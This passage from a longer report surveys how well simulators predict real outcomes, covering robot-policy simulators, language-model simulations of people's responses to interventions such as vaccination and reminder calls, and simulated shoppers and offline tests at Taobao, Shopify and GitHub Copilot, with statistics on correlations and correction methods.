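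In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and tested five policies that had never trained on real data from that arm. Four were models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The fifth was an LLM agent that writes code to control the arm and uses one of the other four, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each policy attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table.

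| Policy | Simulated successes out of 45 | Real successes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality, and the Pearson correlation is 0.90. But the simulator overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points and poorly predicted the gaps between policies. Galaxea 0.5 beat GR00T by 11 points in simulation and by 29 in reality. With 45 attempts each, even the real order is partly uncertain, since the agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 on the real arm could easily be due to chance. Some of the overstatement arose because the robot often knocked the real plastic bin out of place. The bin was much lighter than the simulated one, which weighing it would have revealed.

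Newer simulators generate video. In December 2025, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team further trained its video model, Veo 2, on robot recordings so that it could predict what the cameras would show next from their current images and a planned sequence of robot poses. The team tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each 8-second video showed the robot succeeding. The study also included more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

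The team also edited the scenes to include new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of change, although that is only four data points. The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the simulated robot shut the lid on the scissors, and the real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. One real test can confirm such a finding, even if the simulator's predicted success rates are inaccurate. But objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos, and contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate.

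A 2026 successor, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues), ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated episodes. The episodes were longer, at 30 seconds, and each started from the first camera images of a real trial in RoboArena, a public benchmark. An AI model scored progress from 0 to 5, so a policy could get partial credit for what it achieved before the simulated video went wrong. The scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). Running all eight policies took 100 hours on one high-end chip.

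Other results are less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in three established simulators, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The simulators' average Spearman correlations with the real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One simulator ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking was uncorrelated with the real one when they changed the lighting and appearance of the scene. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a simulator's ranking of five policies had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with published real results, meaning it put eight of the ten pairs in the right order.

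Rankings have still transferred better than absolute success rates in most of these comparisons. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons, even though the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in a reconstructed scene ranked three policies correctly on both tasks but underestimated their success rates. Simulation can also overestimate success, so applying a standard discount to its results will not correct the errors.

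A simulator can overestimate a policy's success if its training data contain few failures. *ProWorld* (2026) fitted a line to its simulator's predictions that implies a policy with a real success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 26% of the time. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced the 26% to about 19%.

Paired trials can also improve the absolute estimate. SureSim, a method described in *Physical AI*, uses a few of them to correct the results of many simulated trials, just as the prediction-powered estimate does for the clinics' reminder calls. It needs 20% to 25% fewer real trials for an equally narrow confidence interval. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that simulated trials add no precision when they correlate weakly with the real ones.

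### Why rankings can survive large errors

The error in a simulated comparison between two policies, π and μ, is the difference between their gaps:

[V̂(π) − V̂(μ)] − [V(π) − V(μ)] = G(π) − G(μ).

If a simulator overstates the performance of two policies by 20 points each, the difference between them is still exact. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a bound on the error that remains when the two errors don't fully cancel. The bound is small when the simulator makes similar errors for both policies and the policies lead to similar situations.

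One study tested 45 policies on each of two control tasks, with a physics program standing in for reality and a learned model as the simulator. The learned model ranked about 98% of policy pairs correctly on one task and 90% on the other. On the second task, it misranked 4% of pairs when both policies came from the same training run and 19% when they came from runs with different random seeds. The first task showed no such advantage for related policies. The simulator's errors also cancel out less reliably in comparisons once policies have trained against it and learned to exploit those errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies from three rebuilt simulators scored higher in simulation than one from the original, but they fell in every test episode.

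Simulator errors that affect only some policies do not cancel out when those policies are compared. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced many failures in a popular benchmark to a fault in its physics engine. After a robot correctly placed a can in a basket, the engine sometimes detected a false collision and threw the can out, in one case at 22 metres per second. The fault penalised only policies good enough to get the can into the basket. With the fault repaired, one model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, and the ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot.

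The same problem could lead an agent to choose the worse policy in the clinics. Suppose calling every patient would raise attendance from 160 to 180, and the fixed-absence simulator predicts this correctly. It also predicts that booking 250 patients would raise attendance to 200, so the agent chooses overbooking. In reality, overbooking brings in 175 patients, five fewer than the calls would have. The simulator's error affects only one of the two options because overbooking lengthens waits and the calls do not. The simulator might still rank two wordings of a reminder correctly, since any error about waits would affect both equally.

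### From robots to patients

The clinics can adopt much of this approach. They can look for each of the four gaps individually, vary the causes they are unsure about, and judge a simulator's rankings separately from its absolute predictions. They should also treat good results in one setting as weak evidence about another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations.

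The clinics cannot easily copy the paired test. Hickok's 225 real attempts took roughly five hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset the table and score the results. The operator could put the objects back in matching positions for every policy, so all five were tested on the same 45 problems. If patients take two months to learn what waits to expect, testing five booking rules at one clinic would take ten months, and patients would start each rule after the first with expectations formed under the previous one. Testing the rules at five clinics at once would be faster, but differences between the clinics would affect the comparison.

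Physics also stays the same when a policy changes. A can's friction doesn't change when a robot learns to grip it, so a measurement made under one policy remains valid under the next. But patients who have waited two hours may book earlier, go elsewhere or stop coming, and then an absence rate measured under the old rule no longer describes them. Robots do change through wear, but this is easier to check. Before each real attempt, Hickok compared the camera's view with a reference image, and the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels over the whole study. The clinics could ask patients how long they expect to wait, but the answers would be a much rougher check.

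Some parts of a clinic are closer to robotics because they do not depend on what patients expect, such as the number of rooms and the time a blood test takes. A simulator that clinics have checked against measurements of these things could be good at comparing two ways of assigning doctors to rooms, even if its predictions about overbooking are worthless.

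## How well do simulated people predict the effects of real interventions?

Patients' reactions are the hardest part of a clinic simulator to get right. An agent can simulate them directly with a language model. It describes each patient to the model, adds the text of a reminder call to half of the descriptions, and asks how likely each patient is to attend. The difference between the average answers with and without the reminder is a simulated treatment effect. Researchers have compared such simulated effects with the results of hundreds of real experiments.

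The most favourable evidence comes from a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. As Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains, they gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and survey questions, then compared its predictions with the real results. The two correlated strongly, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling published findings.

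However, the predicted effects were too large. Bickley puts them at around twice the real ones. Correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome at once, which is closer to what an agent does when it compares fifty wordings of a reminder.

Results are similar in other large collections of studies. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict the outcomes of field experiments, which study behaviour in real settings, and tested it on 276 of them. *The AI interviewer* reports that the system was about 78% accurate, and *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries. *The AI interviewer* also describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced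 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. An agent would have to predict interactions to choose which reminder to send to each patient.

### Why a high correlation can go with wrong sizes

Simulated effects can correlate perfectly with real ones even if every prediction is the wrong size. Suppose three new wordings of the reminder cut missed appointments by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, but the simulated patients give cuts of 2, 4 and 6. If a new wording is worth the extra staff time only when it cuts missed appointments by at least 3 points, the agent would wrongly approve the second one, because its predicted cut is 4 points and its real cut is 2.

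Simulations that double the size of an effect also lead to trials that are too small. An agent that expects the share of missed appointments to fall from 20% to 16% would plan a trial with about 2,900 appointments. If the share actually falls only to 18%, a trial of that size has a 28% chance of detecting the change, and the clinics might drop a wording that works.

Halving every prediction would help if simulations always overstated effects by the same factor. But with a correlation of 0.85, even the best straight-line correction leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.85²), or about 53%, of the standard deviation of the real effects. If that standard deviation is 4 points, the typical error is about 2 points, as large as the effect of the second wording.

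Pooling many experiments can also make a correlation look more useful than it is. Suppose two messages on one topic have effects of 1 and 2 points, and two messages on another topic have effects of 10 and 11. A model that predicts 2 and 1 for the first pair and 11 and 10 for the second has a correlation of 0.98 across the four effects, yet it ranks the worse message first both times. The correlation is high because the model correctly predicts which topic produces larger effects. The difference between predicting effects across topics and comparing messages within a topic may partly explain the lower correlations in the megastudies.

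### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

People who simulate a new intervention usually have no experiment to check the simulation against, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this resemblance is evidence that the simulated effects are accurate.

One study tested three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant had received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The researchers gave the models a profile of each participant and the text of any intervention that person had received. The models predicted belief in climate change, support for climate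 policies, and how much people would do in a task that could get up to eight trees planted, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these predictions with those of two simple regressions fitted to human data.

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 and 23.7 points |
| Average error in a treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

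The models' errors were 1.07 times those of the regressions for answers, but 2.10 times for effects.

A simulation can get the rates of an outcome wrong but the treatment effect right, or the reverse, because the effect is the difference between two rates. Suppose a call raises attendance from 80% to 84%. If simulated people attend 60% of the time without a call and 64% with one, both rates are 20 points too low, but the simulated effect is correct. If they attend 82% of the time in either case, both rates are within 2 points of the truth, but the simulated effect is zero instead of 4 points.

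Prompts that make simulated answers more realistic can make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose between prompts using data only from people who had received no intervention, as a team without experimental results would have to. Showing the model how six similar people had responded produced the most realistic answers, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which made the model work through a theory of how values lead to action, reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but its results for realism were mixed, so a team that selected prompts for realism could easily have discarded it.

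Across the 62 countries, the rank correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Noise in the experiment may have weakened this correlation. An average country had only about 80 people in each of the 12 conditions, so if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each observed effect has a standard error of about 4 points. But the other results don't depend on this correlation, and Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship between realism and effect accuracy in two more climate experiments with 20,785 participants.

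The largest errors were in predicting what people did rather than what they thought. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with effort in the tree-planting task among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory prompt. When the researchers reversed the argument of an intervention's text, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but the predicted effects on action changed in no consistent direction. The model seems to have predicted behaviour largely from attitudes. This cannot fully explain the errors, because the theory prompt produced both the highest correlation and the most accurate predicted effects. It is still a reason for the clinics to be cautious, since a patient who likes the wording of a reminder may miss the appointment anyway.

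### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of actual behaviour using two field experiments that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and checked the results in official records. The Swedish trial randomised individuals and included a payment of 200 kronor. The trial in rural Ghana randomised whole villages and included two sizes of cash incentive.

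The researchers split each trial into a pilot sample (20% of the units), a sample reserved for later use (20%) and a held-out sample (60%). They tested GPT-4o as released, and four open models both as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data. They fine-tuned some versions on 87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys, and others on the trial's own pilot sample.

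| Source of the estimate | Effect of the Swedish payment on vaccination |
|---|---|
| Four models fine-tuned on related studies | 45, 20, 8 and −5 points |
| GPT-4o as released | 4.2 points |
| Four models fine-tuned on the pilot | 1.6, 1.6, 2.5 and 2.8 points |
| Raw difference in the pilot | 1.6 points |
| Held-out participants | 4.7 points |

An agent that relied on one of the models fine-tuned on related studies could have concluded that the payment would greatly improve the campaign's results or that it would backfire. Three of these four models were far too sensitive to how the intervention was described. The description accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in their predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The training data also contained only two cash incentives for which behaviour was recorded, and a labelling mistake made one of them look harmful. Better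 data might have helped, but the mistake can't explain why three of the models predicted too large an effect.

### Why models tuned on a pilot copied the pilot

Fine-tuning on the pilot made the simulated participants look much more realistic. In both trials, more than 80% of the simulated vaccination rates came within sampling error of the real ones. But the simulated effects followed those in the pilot, including the part due to chance.

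Fine-tuning adjusts a model to better predict each pilot participant's outcome, and capturing the treatment effect improves those predictions very little. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of 5 points changes the average squared error by only about 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore predict individuals well and still get the effect wrong. Anything it learns about the effect comes from the difference between the pilot's groups, and it cannot separate the real effect from chance in that difference. The Swedish pilot had about 1,650 people in six groups, few enough that chance can easily produce a difference of 3 or 4 points.

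The pilot in Ghana had only ten or eleven villages for each intervention, and by chance the larger cash incentive appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. Among held-out participants, it raised vaccination by 11.2 points. The prompts named each participant's village, and the models mostly learned which villages had high vaccination rates. Village identity explained 96% to 99% of the variation in their predictions for the pilot. This knowledge helped little in other villages, where the models predicted that the smaller incentive would raise vaccination by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The actual increase was 13.3 points.

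Simulation can hide how small the clinics' pilot was. Suppose calls really raise attendance by 4 points, and the clinics call 100 patients and compare them with 100 they don't call. In nearly a quarter of such pilots, attendance would be lower among the patients who were called. If it were 2 points lower, a model tuned on the pilot could simulate 10,000 patients and produce the same 2-point fall with a margin of error of ±1.6 points. The agent would appear to have strong evidence against a policy that works, even though all of that evidence came from 200 people.

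The Swedish models' predicted effects were typically off by 2.3 to 3.0 points across the five interventions, which is within the error of up to 3.5 points that sampling noise in the held-out results could produce by itself. But forecasting no effect for every intervention gave an error of 2.3 points, and reusing the pilot's estimates gave 1.7. Even with about 8,300 participants, the trial was too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the interventions.

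### Did the model already know the result?

GPT-4o's prediction for the payment may be accurate partly because its training data included the trial's result, a problem called training-data contamination. The model was trained after the Swedish researchers published their findings, and its prediction of 4.2 points equals the effect they reported for the whole trial, while the effect among held-out participants was 4.7 points. Contamination may also have affected the best predictions for Ghana, which came from a model called Qwen3 32B.

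Contamination is hard to prove or rule out. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o's training data, but the developers of OLMo 2, another of the models, have released its training data. Batistoni and colleagues found the Swedish trial there, yet OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the trial's results. A model may be unable to use a result it saw in training, so finding a study in the training data does not prove that the model remembered it.

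The unpublished experiments in the *Nature* study are therefore some of the most important evidence in favour of simulated people. Similar published studies may still have improved the predictions, but an agent would have that help too, unless it was testing something like a new reminder for a particular group of clinics and nothing similar had ever been published.

### Simulated groups

Patients often decide with a partner or a parent, which a simulation of isolated individuals leaves out. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human groups on three foreign-policy problems. One tested whether people take more risks in an epidemic when they read about lives lost instead of lives saved. Groups either discussed the problem as equals or advised a leader who made the decision. Each simulated member was a GPT-4o agent with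 a profile from the original survey. It could read the discussion and either contribute or pass.

The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. GPT-4o may also have seen the results in training, since the original experiments appeared in 2022, before the model existed, and the epidemic problem is a version of a textbook example.

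The simulated groups were less useful for predicting who reacts most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 ways an effect might depend on a person's characteristics. Humans and simulations agreed on 91, all of them cases where neither showed a significant difference. The simulation reproduced none of the six significant differences among the humans and produced eleven that the humans did not show. Members of simulated groups also ended up closer to agreement than real members did on two of the three problems.

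### Does more personal detail help?

A natural remedy is to tell the model more about each person, creating what is often called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of real Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on the same people and their twins. The new studies reduced the risk of contamination, which the researchers saw as a weakness of earlier tests with more positive results.

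| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The digital twins were 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Using 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The extra detail did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguished one person from another, but only to 0.20, which is still weak. For an average outcome, the twins' mean answer was about as accurate as the mean of ten real people. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) similarly reports that digital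 twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

Comparisons with opinion polls give much the same result. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that when Pew Research Center compared a synthetic survey with its own polling, the synthetic survey estimated public opinion poorly, with errors especially likely for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also made some answers look nearly universal. If nearly all simulated patients said they would come after a reminder, the agent would learn nothing about the minority who still stay away, whom it most needs to understand.

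Personal detail can make the answers worse. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits human research participants. When the model simulated individuals with demographic profiles, the error in the distribution of answers was three times as large as when it was asked for the overall result. The agent might get a better forecast by asking what share of patients will attend than by simulating each patient.

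These studies mostly test how well simulations predict people's answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well simulations predict treatment effects. The groups with the largest errors may also differ between the two tasks. Bickley reports that the *Nature* study's predictions of effects were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, but Pew's synthetic survey was particularly prone to errors about Republicans.

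### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small models that Li and Ji used are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better. But the newest evidence on survey answers is still unfavourable. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. When the models answered as members of a particular group, their answers were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. They did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They also failed to show some real differences between groups in access to services. This is a serious problem for clinics, where patients may miss appointments because they have trouble getting there.

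Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has tested several popular ways to improve simulated respondents. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. One system came within about 2 points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but it missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

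Forecasting an election before the vote avoids the contamination problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races. Forecasts from synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls on the same day. Verasight has a commercial interest in this result, but anyone can check the forecasts against the election results.

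All of these newer tests concern opinions or votes, and how realistic a model's answers are is weak evidence of how accurately it predicts effects. For example, a leading model could misjudge how many low-income patients attend and still correctly predict how much a call would help them. Testing whether current models predict effects accurately would require repeating the *Nature* study with those models and recent, unpublished experiments.

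Training models on experiments might also improve their predictions. Batistoni and colleagues acknowledge that models fine-tuned on large collections of experiments now predict people's choices in familiar tasks with considerable accuracy. But much smaller models can achieve a good deal of that accuracy after training on the same data, and the successes come from groups of closely related studies. The clinics could benefit if their agent is comparing slight variations on reminders that others have already tested, but there may be no such group of studies on overbooking.

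### The case for using simulated people to choose what to test

Supporters propose using simulations to aid experiments rather than replace them. Zhu and colleagues recommend simulations for identifying treatments worth testing on real groups, and Bickley suggests using them to supplement small pilot studies. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, researcher Anthis suggests that another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

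To choose what to test, an agent only needs the simulation to rank the options usefully. Suppose the agent has fifty wordings whose real effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the clinics have time to try just one. If both the effects and the predictions are normally distributed, the wording with the best simulated result will on average beat a randomly chosen one by 2.25 points times the correlation between predicted and real effects. That is 1.9 points at a correlation of 0.85 and 0.4 points at 0.2. Even the smaller gain may be worth having, because the simulation costs almost nothing and the real trial will measure the wording's true effect. The correlation for fifty similar wordings is probably well below 0.85, though, since that figure comes from experiments on many different topics.

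Human forecasts can also improve the ranking. In the *Nature* study, combining them with the model's predictions was more accurate than using either alone. Receptionists who talk to patients every day could rank the fifty wordings in an hour, and their experience might add information that the model's predictions lack.

The main risk of screening is that the simulation will underrate a good wording, which nobody will then try. If it overrates one, the trial will expose the error. These mistakes could also be systematic. Li and Ji found that the models predicted the effects of interventions based on social norms better than those of interventions that asked people to imagine an experience, perhaps because norms are more explicit in text. An agent that always used the simulated ranking might therefore keep rejecting the same kind of good idea. The clinics could discover this by occasionally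 testing a low-ranked wording chosen at random.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Prediction-powered inference lets the clinics use simulated patients without having to trust them. The same method that corrected average attendance earlier can correct a treatment effect. Suppose the clinics randomly divide 1,000 patients into those who get a call and those who don't, and calls raise attendance by 3 points. The agent then simulates the same 1,000 patients and finds an effect of 7 points, and simulates all 10,000 patients and finds 8. The corrected estimate is

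τ̂ = τ_real + λ (τ_all − τ_same).

Here τ_real is the effect in the real trial, τ_same is the simulated effect for the same patients, and τ_all is the simulated effect for all patients. The weight λ sets how much the simulation influences the estimate. With λ = 1 the estimate is 3 + (8 − 7) = 4 points, and with λ = 0 it is the trial's 3 points. The simulation overstates the effect by 4 points among the trial's patients, but this hardly matters because the overstatement is in both simulated figures and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

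Poor predictions do not bias the estimate in a properly randomised sample, but they can make it noisier. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a quarter of the human results gave an average error of 0.086 when used alone. Adding simulated people with full weight increased the error to 0.100, and adding them with a weight estimated from the data reduced it only to 0.085. The typical estimated weight was between 0.11 and 0.12. When the human sample overrepresented certain kinds of people, the full correction reduced the error in 41% of tests but increased the average error.

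As with average attendance, the gain depends on how well the predictions tell individuals apart. In the Swedish vaccination trial, the size of the real sample that would have given the same precision without any predictions was almost exactly

n_eff = n / (1 − 0.75ρ²).

Here n is the number of people in the estimate with real outcomes, and 0.75 is the share of the combined data that had only predictions. The correlation ρ measures how well the predictions match real outcomes after the analysis accounts for the intervention and the other facts it uses.

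| Correlation ρ | Equivalent increase in the real sample |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 92% |

The best gain in the Swedish study was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the 1,657. It came from models fine-tuned on the pilot, using profiles that included participants' answers to four questions about their attitudes to vaccination. A logistic regression on those four answers gained 9% to 15% and was within 3 percentage points of the best language model for every intervention, so the language models added little to what an ordinary statistical method could achieve. GPT-4o gained 6% to 11% without fine-tuning, which could be useful to a clinic that has no pilot data to fit a regression.

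The gain also depended on using each simulated person's probability of getting vaccinated. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced these probabilities with simulated yes-or-no answers, the average gain from the pilot-tuned models fell from 10% to 2%. An agent should therefore ask how likely each patient is to attend instead of simulating a yes-or-no choice.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several such estimators improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions. Sometimes the money is better spent on the design of the trial. In Ghana, no gain from the models was distinguishable from zero. The researchers had taken their real outcomes from 45 whole villages, and they calculated that spreading the same number of participants across 134 villages would have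 cut the standard error by 31% to 41%. In the middle of that range, the improvement was equivalent to measuring 2.7 times as many people under the original design.

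## How have policies tested in simulation fared in the real world?

Some organisations have tested a policy in simulation, put it into effect and measured the result, which is the whole sequence planned for the clinics' agent. Most of the published cases come from online services, which can run a live experiment on almost any change and finish it within weeks.

### Taobao's virtual customers

In an early case, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, used only simulated customers to train a policy for ranking search results on Taobao, a shopping site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. One neural network generated customers and their search requests. Another imitated how customers respond to a page of results, by buying something, turning to the next page or leaving. A third was trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones, and the imitation improved until the two were hard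 to tell apart. The researchers then trained the ranking policy on these customers, rewarding it for each purchase.

The simulator was built from unusually good data. The team first had Taobao rank products at random for some real customers, which produced about 400 million records. Because the rankings were random, they covered a wide range, and no hidden factor could have affected both the rankings and the purchases.

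In live tests, customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages ranked by the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies fitted to the same records without a simulator. This is evidence that the simulator could find a better policy. The paper gives no simulated forecast of the purchase rate, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator could predict the size of the improvement.

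Shi and colleagues also saw the search exploit the simulator's errors. A powerful learning algorithm could find policies that did well with virtual customers and poorly with real ones. They reduced the problem by changing the reward to

r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)),

where r is the original reward, a is the list of numbers that sets the ranking, and ‖a‖ is its overall size. The constants μ and ρ set where the penalty begins and how steeply it grows. With the team's values of μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, an action of size 0.51 loses a third of its reward. Most recorded actions were small, so the penalty kept the policy close to the data. In live tests, policies trained with it always outsold those trained without it. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the simulator is most accurate for policies that resemble the old one, and those offer the least improvement.

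The simulator also went out of date. The team tested a policy trained on one day's data in new simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank as the data got newer. A policy trained in a simpler simulator, which only copied customers' recorded responses, did worse than random ranking after a month.

### Simulated shoppers before live tests

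Language models now let companies simulate shoppers without first collecting hundreds of millions of records. The best test of this so far comes from Shopify, which hosts online shops. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with live A/B tests at 50 shops in 16 countries. Each shop had tested a new visual design against its old one. For each shop, 600 AI agents looked at the pages, clicked through the real site and decided whether to put anything in the cart. The agents were given traits, such as how sensitive they were to price and how thoroughly they searched, based on the behaviour of earlier visitors to the same shop.

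The outcome was the change in the share of visits in which a shopper added something to the cart. The table shows how often the simulation got the direction of that change right and the correlation between the simulated and real changes.

| Version of the simulation | Correct direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77% | 0.55 |
| Without screenshots of the pages | 70% | 0.49 |
| Without buyer profiles | 44% | 0.02 |
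| Without memory of earlier pages | 42% | 0.00 |

The full system predicted the right direction at 77% of the shops (95% interval 66% to 87%), so it almost certainly did better than a coin toss. A simulation takes about five minutes per shop and a live test takes weeks, which makes simulation attractive for deciding what to test first. It is much less useful as a replacement for the live test, because it predicted the wrong direction at nearly a quarter of the shops and its correlation of 0.55 with the real changes accounts for only 30% of their variation. The 77% should also be compared with the score from always predicting an increase, which would be 70% if 70% of the new designs had increased purchases.

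In a weaker version of the system, agents without buyer profiles still browsed the shops and chose products, but their predictions were useless. The team needed the 50 live results to know which version to trust. The researchers selected tests with plenty of traffic, a clear visual change and no overlapping sale or price change. Each shop contributed only one pair of designs, so the study doesn't show whether the system could rank more than two designs for the same shop.

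Two smaller studies provide much weaker evidence. One, *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), simulated a change to Amazon's search filters while a live test of the same change ran on two million customers. In the simulation, 414 of 500 agents bought something with the shorter list of filters and 403 of 500 with the full list. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.51, but those counts give a value of about 0.8. A difference that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The live test pointed in the same direction, but that would happen half the time by chance. The agents also took only about 6 actions per visit, while real customers took 16.

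*PAARS* (2025) simulated three past tests on a retail site. The simulations got the direction of the change in sales right in two of the tests, but the simulated changes were 10 to 30 times too large. The paper suggests that the agents' shopping instructions made them too likely to buy.

### Offline tests of GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Its developers face a version of the clinics' problem, because a correct suggestion can still interrupt someone who doesn't want it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how they replaced three separate models with one, first merging two and then adding the third. Before each live experiment, they screened candidate models with offline tests. In one, software replayed recorded editing sessions and scored the candidate's suggestions. In another,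 an AI judge predicted whether programmers would accept or reject them.

Twenty candidates went through a complete live experiment, so the team could compare their offline scores with real behaviour. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

| Offline measure | Live measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on replayed sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on replayed sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
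| Judge's ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Number of cases with no suggestion | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |

Candidates with better scores on the replayed sessions tended to annoy people more. Gong and colleagues think this test may partly measure how often a model makes suggestions, whether or not anyone wants them. The judge's ratio was more useful because a better ratio went with fewer dismissals in both phases. The last correlation changed sign between phases, so a team that relied on it after the first phase would have chosen badly in the second.

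None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about ten experiments per phase, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.65 to reach the usual 5% level even before that correction. The screening probably also weakened the correlations, because candidates with poor offline scores rarely reached a live experiment, so the comparison covers mostly models that had already done fairly well.

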